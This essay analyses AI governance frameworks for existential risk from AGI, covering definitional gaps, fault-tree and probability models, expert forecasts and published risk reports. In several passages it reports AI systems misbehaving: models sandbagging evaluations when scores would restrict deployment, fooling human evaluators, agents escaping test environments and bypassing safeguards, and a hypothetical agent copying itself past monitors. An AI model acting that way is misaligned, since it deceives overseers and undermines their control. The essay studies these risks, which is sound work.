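# Governance frameworks for existential risk from AGI, and the missing standard definition

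## What a framework for AGI risk has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as writing, calculating, planning and learning an unfamiliar job, but its exact meaning is disputed. By 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, had all stated that they aimed to build AGI, according to the expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

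Some researchers believe that AGI or superintelligence poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A governance framework is a set of rules for preventing these outcomes. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists many proposals: temporary or permanent pauses in AI development, licensing, safety practices inside companies, controls on the inputs to AI, and new international institutions. Nearly all of them need some way to tell dangerous systems from the rest. It is far from clear that "AGI", the obvious term for the dangerous systems, is enough to distinguish them.

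### Misalignment, autonomy and loss of control

Goal misalignment means that a system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour, so the agent's perfect record did not show which aim it had learned.

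Developers can also cause misalignment by rewarding an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

An agent that runs past a coin does no harm, but the stakes rise with autonomous decision-making, where a system plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot might draft an email for its user to send, while an AI agent asked to fill a job vacancy might search for candidates, write to them, book interviews and pay for advertising before anyone checks its work. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the literature on such systems, reports no consensus on what makes something an agent. It reports only some common features, such as a degree of independent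 planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets.

Loss of control becomes a serious worry when a misaligned system is also autonomous and very capable. Suppose such a system pursues an aim its developers did not intend. If they notice, they will correct it or shut it down, and the aim will go unmet. A plan that hides the discrepancy or makes shutdown harder therefore serves the aim better, and a system that is good enough at planning may find one. The system need not be malicious or conscious. In the extreme case, which Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If the system's aim leaves no room for human interests, the result could be humanity's marginalisation or extinction.

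To undermine human control, an AI system must have the capabilities to do so, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The last condition is easy to overlook. A system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, regardless of what either has learned. People can also lose control more slowly, without any system resisting them, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

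Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the day posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They also reported that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this limitation on longer tasks was bound to ease quickly. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. None of these incidents was a permanent loss of control, but they show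 that agents can get past barriers meant to contain them.

### The five parts of a framework

Any governance framework has to settle five things: which systems it covers, what triggers a duty, what the duty is, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The trigger is the condition that brings the rule into force for a given system or developer. A speed limit, for example, covers motor vehicles. Driving past the sign triggers the duty to stay below the posted speed, a camera checks drivers' speed, and the penalty for a breach is a fine.

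A hypothetical rule such as "No one may train an AGI without a licence" would be unenforceable, however strict it sounds, if nobody could say whether a given system is an AGI.

The trouble starts with the systems covered. A definition in a statute fixes the scope of the law and of the agency's power to enforce it, as the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains. Where the statute is silent, courts in many jurisdictions fall back on a term's ordinary meaning, which may be some way from what experts had in mind. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act ran into a problem of this kind. It was to govern "high impact systems" but left the meaning of that phrase to later regulations, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper on the vagueness of the term "AI", cites the gap as a reason why the bill stalled and failed. (The bill finally died when the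 parliamentary session ended, so the missing definition cannot carry all the blame.)

The invented rule applies when training starts, before the system exists, so the developer would have to predict whether the finished product will be an AGI. Because developers cannot fully predict what a model will do, two companies with identical plans could honestly reach opposite answers, and only the more cautious one would apply for a licence.

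An official needs a definition of AGI to decide what a licence covers and what an applicant must show. If an AGI is a system that could escape human control, the applicant should show that it can contain the system. If an AGI is a system that can do most paid work, containment may be irrelevant, and the official might ask about employment instead.

An inspector might find a training run in progress at a data centre and a developer who describes the product as an office assistant, but she would have no standard definition to compare the system with. A sanction would be just as hard to impose, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the system was an AGI, and the defence could call many experts whose published definitions exclude it. Courts are also reluctant to punish people under a rule that they could not have applied to their own conduct beforehand.

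The rule still has some meaning, since a pocket calculator is plainly not an AGI and a machine that outdid every human at every task plainly would be. Law also works with vague words such as "reasonable", because courts have worked out their meaning over many cases. But the doubtful cases for "AGI" are the most advanced systems, which the rule exists to cover. Working out the meaning case by case is also a poor method if a single wrong decision could be irreversible.

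One way around the problem is to define the developer instead of the system. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* acknowledged that AGI had no generally accepted definition and that its own was vague. Its survey asked about "AGI labs", meaning organisations with the stated goal of building AGI. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded, and 98% of them agreed at least somewhat that such labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and submit to outside audits of their models. So people can agree on duties without agreeing on what AGI is, though the researchers suspected that the abstract wording of the statements had raised the level of agreement. If a binding law defined developers the same way, a company could also leave its scope by rewriting its mission statement.

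### Three complaints about the definition

The complaint that "AGI has no definition" can mean at least three things, which people often conflate. There may be no agreed meaning of the term, no way to measure whether a system meets it, or no one with the authority to act on the result. A speed limit has all three, since everyone agrees what a kilometre per hour is, cameras can measure speed, and the police have the authority to act on the reading. For AGI, each is missing to some degree.

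*The term "AGI" has no agreed meaning.* OpenAI alone has used two wordings. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a later, simpler version refers to AI systems "generally smarter than humans". A system could well satisfy the second without being autonomous enough for the first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that "AGI" is a contested concept, in the sense of the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Such a concept carries a value judgement, and rival parties keep disputing it even though they know it is disputed. The paper's evidence includes the quarrel that followed a 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early advanced model. Both sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted. If the paper is right, more evidence about what AI can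 do will not settle what "AGI" means.

Legislators can still regulate AGI without a standard definition. A statute can define the term for its own purposes, more broadly or narrowly than in ordinary use, without waiting for scientists to agree. But that definition may not cover the right systems.

*The meaning cannot be measured.* Even if everyone accepted the wording in OpenAI's charter, someone would still have to list the economically valuable kinds of work, decide how many of them make "most", choose the humans for comparison and run the tests. A rule needs an operational definition, one that names the test or observation people use to decide whether something qualifies. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares one recent model with the many tests that researchers have proposed, states that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

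*Nobody has authority to apply the definition.* Even with an agreed definition and a good test, somebody must be entitled to obtain the system, test it and announce a result that binds the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has the expertise. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on their goodwill. In the United States, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House in September 2026. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

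The three complaints call for different remedies, and progress on one may do nothing for the others. A perfect test would not give the British institute a right to enter a laboratory, and an international inspectorate with full powers would still need to know what to look for. A body with authority could, however, impose a definition, as legislatures often do, while agreeing on a definition would not give anyone authority. The vagueness of the word "AGI" may therefore be a smaller obstacle to regulation than the lack of anyone in a position to enforce the rule.

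### Compute, evaluations and proxies

People who draft rules often replace "AGI" with something they can count or test. The most common choice is training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total in advance from the planned hardware and running time, so a compute threshold can be applied before the system exists.

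The main alternative is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluations measure the danger more directly, but their results can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would restrict their deployment.

Compute is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the rule is about. A proxy works only as long as the two remain closely related. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes the American export controls of the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that the government had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective.

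Some binding laws already use proxies instead of a definition of AGI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the European Union and South Korea each pair a definition with a numerical threshold, but the thresholds differ. A model whose training compute falls between them is classed as posing systemic risk in the EU but is outside the Korean category. The same survey found definitions in only five of the twenty binding instruments in its sample, so missing definitions are more common in AI law than the arguments about AGI might suggest.

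### Where matters stand in December 2026

Very capable AI agents are now widely used, including by the companies that build them. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay excluding equity. That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly claimed that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society notes that neither specified a definition or a test. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026). The next day Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line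 in the sand*, 2026). No binding international rule on AGI exists. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but will need the support of the United States and China.

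## Analysing how AGI could lead to catastrophe

Anyone drafting a rule to prevent catastrophe first needs an account of how it could happen, because the rule has to interrupt the process somewhere. Researchers have produced such accounts by philosophical argument, by drawing the kind of diagrams engineers use for nuclear plants, by studying an imagined machine in detail and by polling experts. More recently, companies have begun writing risk reports on their own models. All of these methods require some description of the system under study, so the lack of a standard definition of AGI hampers them all, some more than others.

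### The peer-reviewed literature up to 2020

In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) set out to find how much peer-reviewed research on the subject existed. In August 2020 they searched three databases for terms such as "strong AI" and "technological singularity" combined with words such as "risk" and "safety". The search returned 136 records, of which 39 were duplicates. They rejected 80 of the remaining 97 based on the title and abstract, and six more after reading the full text. They then added five articles from the bibliographies, for a total of 16.

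Eight of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions, five built models, two assessed whether existing risk standards and legal institutions could cope with AGI, and one surveyed people's perceptions. Only three described what the AGI would do. One covered a dozen professions, smart homes and self-driving vehicles, another described a malicious AI, and the third covered AI in manufacturing, communication and technology. The other 13 discussed AGI in general. McLean and colleagues, who approach the subject from human factors (the study of how people and technical systems work together), consider this lack of detail a significant limitation. Most formal methods of risk assessment start from a system's tasks and goals, so an analyst who knows neither can only guess at what might go wrong.

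They sorted the risks in the 16 articles into six categories: AGI escaping its owners' control, AGI having or developing unsafe goals, the development of unsafe AGI (for instance in a race to be first), AGI with poor ethics and values, inadequate management of AGI, and existential risks. The list works as an inventory but not as a basis for calculating risk, because a single disaster could fall under inadequate management, which is a cause, escape, which is an event, and existential risk, which concerns an outcome.

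McLean and colleagues also complained that AGI had no single agreed definition, and that the articles used at least half a dozen names for machine intelligence at or above human level. They proposed standardising the terms through Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Their own paper uses the term inconsistently. Its introduction describes AGI as expected to exceed human intelligence in every respect, while its methods section includes anything at human level or above.

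The review is now six years out of date, and it left out conference papers, preprints and books. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so 16 is surely an undercount of the serious research. Those omissions do not explain why 13 of the 16 papers never described the system whose risks they discussed.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) stood out to McLean and colleagues as the only one of the modelling studies to combine social controls, restraints on the AI and the design of its goals. It uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The analyst puts the accident, called the "top event", at the top and works backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, while an OR gate joins causes of which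 any one is enough.

In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces a series of ever more intelligent successors, ending in a superintelligence that becomes powerful enough to dominate the world and then causes a global catastrophe. Directly below the top event, an AND gate joins two conditions: the superintelligence gains that power, and it acts unsafely. Each of these depends on three more:

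1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible at all.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so that nothing stops the self-improvement or restrains its result.
4. The designers try and fail to give the AI safe goals, or never try.
5. The AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

All six conditions must hold for this particular catastrophe to happen, so blocking any one of them prevents it. Engineers use the term "minimal cut set" for a combination of events that is just enough to cause an accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, also uses the term. At this level, the tree has only one minimal cut set, which contains all six conditions. A regulator could therefore look for the condition that is easiest to block.

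Further down, OR gates add more routes. For the second condition, Barrett and Baum list several kinds of seed AI, including AGI, a digital copy of a human brain, and a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than humans at most things but exceptionally good at programming and AI research. A rule that covers only systems with broad, human-level ability would miss the specialist, which could start the same process.

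The logic of some gates is uncertain. Suppose designers can make an AI's goals safe either before launch or while it is improving itself, and that each attempt has a 0.5 chance of failing, independently of the other. If one success is enough for safety, catastrophe requires both attempts to fail, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If safety requires both attempts to succeed, one failure is enough for catastrophe, and the chance rises to 0.75. Barrett and Baum did not know which was right, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". They also describe containment inconsistently, joining its two layers of failure with "or" in one sentence and restating the point with "and" in the next. "And" fits their definitions better, because a superintelligence that improves itself without limit but stays contained has not gained power over anyone.

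The tree also shows where people could intervene. Barrett and Baum connect it to five measures: having boards review risky research, supporting safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. A review board, for example, acts on the second condition by stopping a project before it produces a seed AI. Barrett and Baum point out that a national board could not review research abroad and might miss a secret project.

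Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still finds analyses of AI catastrophe hard to use for practical decisions, such as where to set a risk threshold or which safeguard to pay for first.

### How the definition changes the estimate

An analyst who puts numbers into such a tree has to decide what counts as an AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.5 chance that somebody builds an AGI by a certain date, a 0.2 chance that it has unsafe goals if built, and a 0.5 chance that containment fails if both happen. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05.

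The estimated risk of catastrophe depends on the definition of "AGI", even if the chance of catastrophe once AGI is built stays at 0.1. A demanding definition might require the system to beat the best humans at every cognitive task. The chance that somebody builds one by the same date might then be only 0.1, which lowers the estimate to 0.01. A loose definition might require the system only to match an ordinary office worker at most tasks. That chance might then be 0.9, which raises the estimate to 0.09, nine times the estimate under the demanding definition, although the actual dangers are the same.

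Keeping the other two numbers is a mistake, because each is a probability conditional on the earlier steps, and one of those steps has changed. A machine that outperforms everyone at everything is presumably much harder to contain than one that can do office work.

Any system that meets the demanding definition also meets the loose one, so a proper re-estimate under the loose definition must count both kinds of system. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that people build the demanding kind, and that such a system has a 0.4 chance of unsafe goals and, if it has them, a 0.75 chance of escaping containment. It contributes 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.03 to the risk. There is a 0.8 chance that people build only the weaker kind. If that kind has a 0.2 chance of unsafe goals and then a 0.1 chance of escape, it contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016. The total risk under the loose definition is therefore 0.046.

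| Definition of AGI | Somebody builds it | Unsafe goals, if built | Containment fails, if both | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Demanding, only the first number changed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Loose, only the first number changed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Demanding, all numbers re-estimated | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Loose, all numbers re-estimated | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.046 |

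The last two results are much closer together. The remaining gap of 0.016, about a third of the total risk in this example, is the risk from systems that the demanding definition leaves out. A licensing law that used that definition would not cover the systems responsible for that third. An analyst can use either definition, provided that every number refers to the same one and somebody also examines what falls outside it. Readers cannot compare two published estimates of "the risk from AGI" unless they know which definition of AGI each one uses.

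### An imagined combat aircraft

Researchers can also work around the missing definition by inventing a specific system and studying that. McLean and colleagues had noticed that none of the 16 articles they reviewed dealt with military AGI, although a 2017 survey had counted military connections in nine of 45 active AGI projects. Paul Salmon, a co-author of the review, later led *When tomorrow comes* (2024), a study of a future uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI.

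Salmon and colleagues first described the purposes and functions of the aircraft's whole working system, the people and machines involved, and the information that passes between them. They then imagined each part and connection failing, one at a time, and asked what would follow. For instance, if the link that carries changed orders from the commander fails, the aircraft may keep pursuing a target the commander no longer wants to attack.

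The risks they found fell into five groups: poor performance, misaligned goals, superintelligence, over-control, and enfeeblement (people losing skills they have handed to the machine). They judged that existing defence procedures could manage most of the performance risks. The risks from misaligned goals and superintelligence were new to conventional safety management and would need new controls, some on the developers and some inside the AGI.

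This is far more concrete than "AGI might harm humanity", and an official could turn many of the findings into requirements. But the researchers supplied the description of the aircraft, so the findings are only as good as their guess about it. The findings may also not apply to, say, an AGI that manages a company's research. The method suits a regulator of one sector better than someone writing a general law.

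### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking

The best-known philosophical argument avoids the word "AGI" differently, by defining systems by the abilities that would make them dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business or military strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand how having power would help them. They don't need to be good at other tasks, such as cooking or writing poetry.

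Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
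4. Some of the misaligned systems that people deploy seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost its power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's argument requires neither a sudden leap in AI capabilities nor a single actor coming to dominate the world, so someone who finds Barrett and Baum's self-improving seed AI far-fetched may still accept it. Carlsmith also thinks humanity's losing control of its future would almost certainly be catastrophic in itself, whereas Barrett and Baum assumed for their analysis, without endorsing the view, that it would not be.

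In a long chain of probabilities, small errors in the same direction compound, and every extra step is another chance to make one. If the right probability for each of six steps is 90%, the result is 53%. Someone who lowers each step to 80% out of caution gets 26%. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith says there are many other reasons to worry about AI, so even a perfect estimate for this argument would not be an estimate of the whole risk.

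### How wording moves expert forecasts

An analyst could use expert surveys to estimate the first number in the chain, the chance that somebody builds the system, but answers in the largest surveys are remarkably sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" meant the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

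The gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. Some respondents may have been considering how slowly workplaces adopt machines, but both questions were only about feasibility. A similar gap had also appeared before 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers to similar questions, which implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

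Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction also depended on the question, ranging from 38% to 51%.

Forecasts from 2026 are further apart still. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, every author thought that AI able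 to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Wording cannot explain all of this gap, since beating top experts at virtually everything sounds at least as hard as beating most professionals. The two groups also consisted of different people, and the first poll took place in April and May, before a summer and autumn of rapid progress. Still, a government trying to estimate when AGI will arrive should check first which milestone a forecast refers to, and then when the forecasters answered. A rule that takes effect only when experts expect AGI soon would be especially vulnerable to these differences.

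### Defining the harm instead of the system

A framework could perhaps avoid the term "AGI" by defining the outcome it is meant to prevent. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tried this for loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing existing definitions and finds that they disagree too. Some writers think loss of control requires superintelligence, while others think a sufficiently capable machine is enough. The *International AI Safety Report* treats it as a state with no clear way to regain control, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily do so. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 covers any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which could describe an AI office assistant that edits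 the wrong file. The Singapore Consensus, a widely signed statement, defines loss of control partly in terms of "advanced AI systems such as AGI", so its definition still depends on the undefined term.

Stix and colleagues proposed sorting events into three degrees by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. If an AI agent deleted a company's records and the staff restored them from a backup the same afternoon, that would presumably be a deviation. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

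They placed the boundaries by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The line between a deviation and the bounded kind follows a threshold the US government uses to identify national-level emergencies. They say none of the boundaries is exact.

With this scheme, an official could require companies to report a serious incident without first deciding whether the system involved was an AGI. The scheme works less well as a trigger for prevention, because nobody can wait for a strict loss of control to see whether the rule applies. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on what people can already inspect: where a system is deployed, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. For example, an AI that schedules maintenance at a power station works in a high-stakes setting, but its operator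 can let it read the sensor data without letting it send commands to the machinery.

The scheme also leaves out human disempowerment, one of the main harms at issue, because Stix and colleagues considered it too uncertain for their method. Yet Carlsmith's fifth and sixth premises describe humanity losing power slowly and without bloodshed, which might cause little economic damage. A framework that copied the three degrees unchanged could therefore fail to cover such a loss of power.

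### Risk reports on actual models

Companies cannot wait for an agreed theory of AGI before releasing their next model, and some now publish assessments of their existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed. It assesses particular models as of July, which does not require deciding whether any of them is an AGI.

Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Several others distinguish misalignment Anthropic knows about from misalignment it might have missed, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each, the report argues that the problem is unlikely, that the expected harm is low, or that safeguards would probably limit the damage. The last two claims are that the analysis considers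 the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

The structure resembles a fault tree read backwards, with each claim supposed to block a route to catastrophe. Some of these claims are much stronger than others. If a model had a severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such a misalignment is very unlikely to exist. That claim rests partly on tests of the models' behaviour, and the report itself lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

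METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

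The "low risk" verdict is less reassuring than it sounds. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, that safety weakens with each more capable release, and METR does not trust the methods meant to detect the change.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or cut any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November with much wider access to non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic about how to read the measurements and thought it plausible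 that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That scenario is close to the branch of Barrett and Baum's 2016 tree in which an AI specialised in AI research, perhaps no match for humans at much else, begins to improve itself.

### Are the scenarios testable?

Sceptics object that none of this is science. No universally recognised AGI exists, and nobody can repeat a catastrophe to measure how often it happens. If humanity is still in charge in 2070, that will neither confirm nor refute Carlsmith's 5% estimate. A fault tree with a box marked "other" in most of its branches cannot be shown to be incomplete, because any unforeseen event fits in the box. Barrett and Baum cite critics including Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who doubted in 2012 that people would ever create human-level AI or that such an AI could go on to produce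 superintelligence. They called belief in a runaway growth of machine intelligence "fideistic", meaning based on faith.

The usual reply is that people can test individual steps in the argument even if they cannot test the whole. Nuclear engineers, for example, can study the risk of a meltdown by measuring how often pumps and valves fail. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) took a similar approach to claims closely related to Carlsmith's. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power, and concluded that the evidence was concerning but inconclusive. A review that can reach an inconclusive result could also have found evidence against the theory, so at least this part of the argument does not rest on faith.

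More recently, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a wave of misalignment incidents, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about cases in which the company's model Claude had hacked people at random. Anthropic told Congress that these cases were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that account. The incidents support Carlsmith's fourth premise if they reflect misaligned goals, but have little bearing on any of his premises if they resulted from a misconfiguration.

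The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than it looks, because an AI model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when an inspector is watching. Cotra, who takes the risk seriously, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. The sceptics are therefore right that nobody should treat 5% or 10% as a measured quantity. Their objection applies equally to anyone who says the risk is negligible, because that estimate is no easier to test.

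An event tree, the counterpart of a fault tree, helps to find the parts of the problem that are easier to test. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains, it starts from an initiating event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Suppose the event is an AI agent trying to copy itself to an outside server. Testers can stage such attempts and count how many the monitoring system misses, and how often staff respond too late to the ones it catches. If the monitor missed one attempt in ten and staff were too slow for a fifth of the rest, 28% of the attempts would succeed (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28). An inspector could repeat the exercise on any company's systems without deciding whether they were AGI. The test would overstate how well the safeguards work if a more capable model could think of attempts that the testers could not.

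## Choosing a definition of AGI

There are many definitions of AGI. A forecaster can use almost any of them as long as she states it, but a legislator has to choose one that will hold up in a dispute. The term itself has two origins, one concerned with usefulness and the other with learning, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that could serve wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, suggested it as the title of a book, which described AGI partly as the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built.

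Later definitions also differ in what they count as achieving AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts them by this difference and points out that three of the most cited measure different quantities, so they are not rival estimates of the same one. Definitions also serve different purposes, and one that gives researchers a good target may be useless to an inspector. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* separates definitions for building advanced AI, for studying its effects on society and for regulating it.

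### Reaching goals in many environments

The most mathematical definition does not mention humans at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what existing definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- **π** is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
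- **μ** is an environment, meaning any situation that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
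- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means adding up the weighted results for every environment that a program can describe.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that performed perfectly in the simpler environment and earned nothing in the other would score 0.125, while an agent with the opposite results would score about 0.001.

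Under these weights, agents score higher if they prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should guess that 10 comes next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Specialists score lower. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, would score very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others.

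A regulator could not use this score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute K for all of them. Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition, not a practical test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), an attempt to build a usable version, states that the original cannot evaluate real agents directly. The formula also sets no score at which an agent becomes an AGI. A regulator could not set the threshold at human level, an obvious choice, because nobody knows what a human would score.

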